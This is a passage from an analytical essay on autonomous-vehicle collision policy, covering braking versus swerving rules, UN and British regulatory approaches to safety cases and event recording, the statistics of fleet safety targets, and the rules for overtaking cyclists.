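The two distances are equal at 16 metres per second, or about 58 km/h. Below that speed, a car with enough room for this swerve also has enough room to stop, so a braking rule costs very little in towns. At 100 km/h, braking alone would hit anyone between about 33 and 54 metres ahead, while a swerve would miss them. If the next lane is empty, the swerve dominates braking, because it is safer for the person ahead and no worse for anyone else. (The calculation leaves out the time the car needs to straighten up, which makes swerving look slightly better than it is.)

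Braking can fail in other ways. It does not remove the danger if an oncoming driver has strayed into the car's lane. On a motorway, it may cause a lorry close behind to run into the car. And it cannot help in Goodall's example, where the car is already stationary and a distracted driver approaches from behind.

Braking by default is therefore a good rule for city streets, and on faster roads it needs the exception in Regulation 157 for swerves into clear space. It is hard to decide how sure the car must be that the space is clear. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a motorcyclist is hidden there, Hölzer's argument alone does not settle whether the car should swerve. A numerical limit of the kind that Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair's argument requires would settle it.

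### How regulators judge compliance

The UN rules for automated driving depend more on three requirements for manufacturers than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning organised procedures for finding and controlling hazards. It must also write a safety case, and monitor its cars in service and report problems.

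A safety case is a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence for each step. For unavoidable collisions, a manufacturer might claim that its cars do not move danger onto bystanders. It could support the claim by describing the software layer that blocks trajectories that would do so and presenting the results of 10,000 simulated emergencies. An inspector can ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether the emergencies were hard enough. But if the law does not settle whether a car may swerve towards a cyclist, a manufacturer could write an equally thorough safety case for a car that would.

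Behaviour tests can reveal some problems that aren't apparent from a written argument. British driving examiners and vehicle inspectors have adapted the framework for assessing human drivers to driverless cars, at first for commercial pilot schemes. An examiner can see whether the car slows for a ball in the road, but has to test unavoidable collisions in simulation or with dummies.

Learned planners are harder to inspect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that end-to-end systems give little insight into why a car acted as it did, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce an event or trace its cause. Japan proposed discussing whether such systems need their own requirements. A few days earlier, Britain had pointed out a more basic problem: some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. The UN body has since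 received a guidance document, dated 13 November, to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently. An earlier draft, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, was meant to explain the requirements without adding new ones, so guidance of that kind cannot fill a gap in the regulation.

Once cars are on the road, regulators can study what happened. The European rules require each car to record when emergency operation starts and ends, when it detects a collision and when it crosses a lane, together with the reason where appropriate. The timestamp may be wrong by up to a second, and a planner can change its plan ten times in that period. The rules also don't require the car to record the manoeuvres that the planner rejected or the risks it estimated for them. An investigator could learn from the record that the car swerved towards a cyclist, but not that braking would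 have scored almost as well. Requiring cars to save the planner's last few sets of scores would be an easy improvement for systems that produce them.

Fleet monitoring can also use near misses, which are far more common than crashes. In a study that the European Commission presented to the UN group, researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. The best single measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. A regulator can use such indicators to detect that a fleet follows other cars too closely, but not to find out whom a car would endanger in an emergency.

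### Why Britain declined a numerical target

Some people suggested that Britain set a target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport decided against it for three reasons. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results. A fair benchmark is hard to find, because roads differ in how dangerous they are and some police forces' crash records are unreliable. Collision data is also available only after cars are in use, so it cannot help a minister decide whether to approve a new car.

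A rough calculation supports the first reason. Suppose human drivers kill one person in every 200 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would still have about a 5% chance of driving 600 million miles without killing anyone, because

$$e^{-600/200} = e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

A company would therefore need to drive about 600 million miles without a death before its record was good evidence that its cars were safer. That is more than twice the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a company could show that it had met a target for injuries in far fewer miles.

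These reasons are convincing for a car's first approval, but less so for later years. The Act already requires a yearly report on how well driverless cars perform, and the department itself cites Waymo's crash figures as evidence that the technology can be safe. Once British fleets have driven enough miles, ministers could set injury targets for each type of road user. Separate figures for cyclists and pedestrians would make principle 6 measurable. Regulators could use these targets to check a fleet's overall record, but not to determine what a car should do in a particular emergency.

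### Rules that conflict on an ordinary road

Most conflicts a driverless car meets are less dramatic. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid white line on her side of the centre to overtake a cyclist only if the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less and the way is clear. If a cyclist is climbing a hill at 12 mph on a road too narrow for a car to pass without crossing such a line, the car has to stay behind under principle 1. A kilometre then takes about three minutes instead of the one minute it would take at 40 mph, and other drivers queue behind.

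Many human drivers would cross the line. A network trained on their driving would probably do the same, which is one reason for principle 10 of the British draft. It requires companies that use human driving data to collect it from drivers who are sober and attentive and who obey the traffic rules.

The car might break a different rule by going slowly, because the draft UN regulation also has a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify that normal interactions, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn, do not count as disruption. Following a slow cyclist where the law forbids overtaking seems like a normal interaction too, but it is not among the examples. If legislators think three minutes is too long, they can raise the 10 mph limit for everyone, which would be better than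 letting each company decide which traffic laws its cars may break.

If the cyclist slows to 10 mph, the car may overtake only if it is safe, and the rule has to define "safe" with a number too. At 30 mph, the car gains on her at 20 mph, so it takes about 3.4 seconds to gain the 30 metres it needs to get past. In that time it travels 45 metres, and an oncoming car at 60 mph travels 90. The driverless car therefore needs at least 135 metres of clear road, plus a margin. A regulator can check this by simulating a bend where the car can see only 120 metres ahead, and refusing approval if the car pulls out to overtake.
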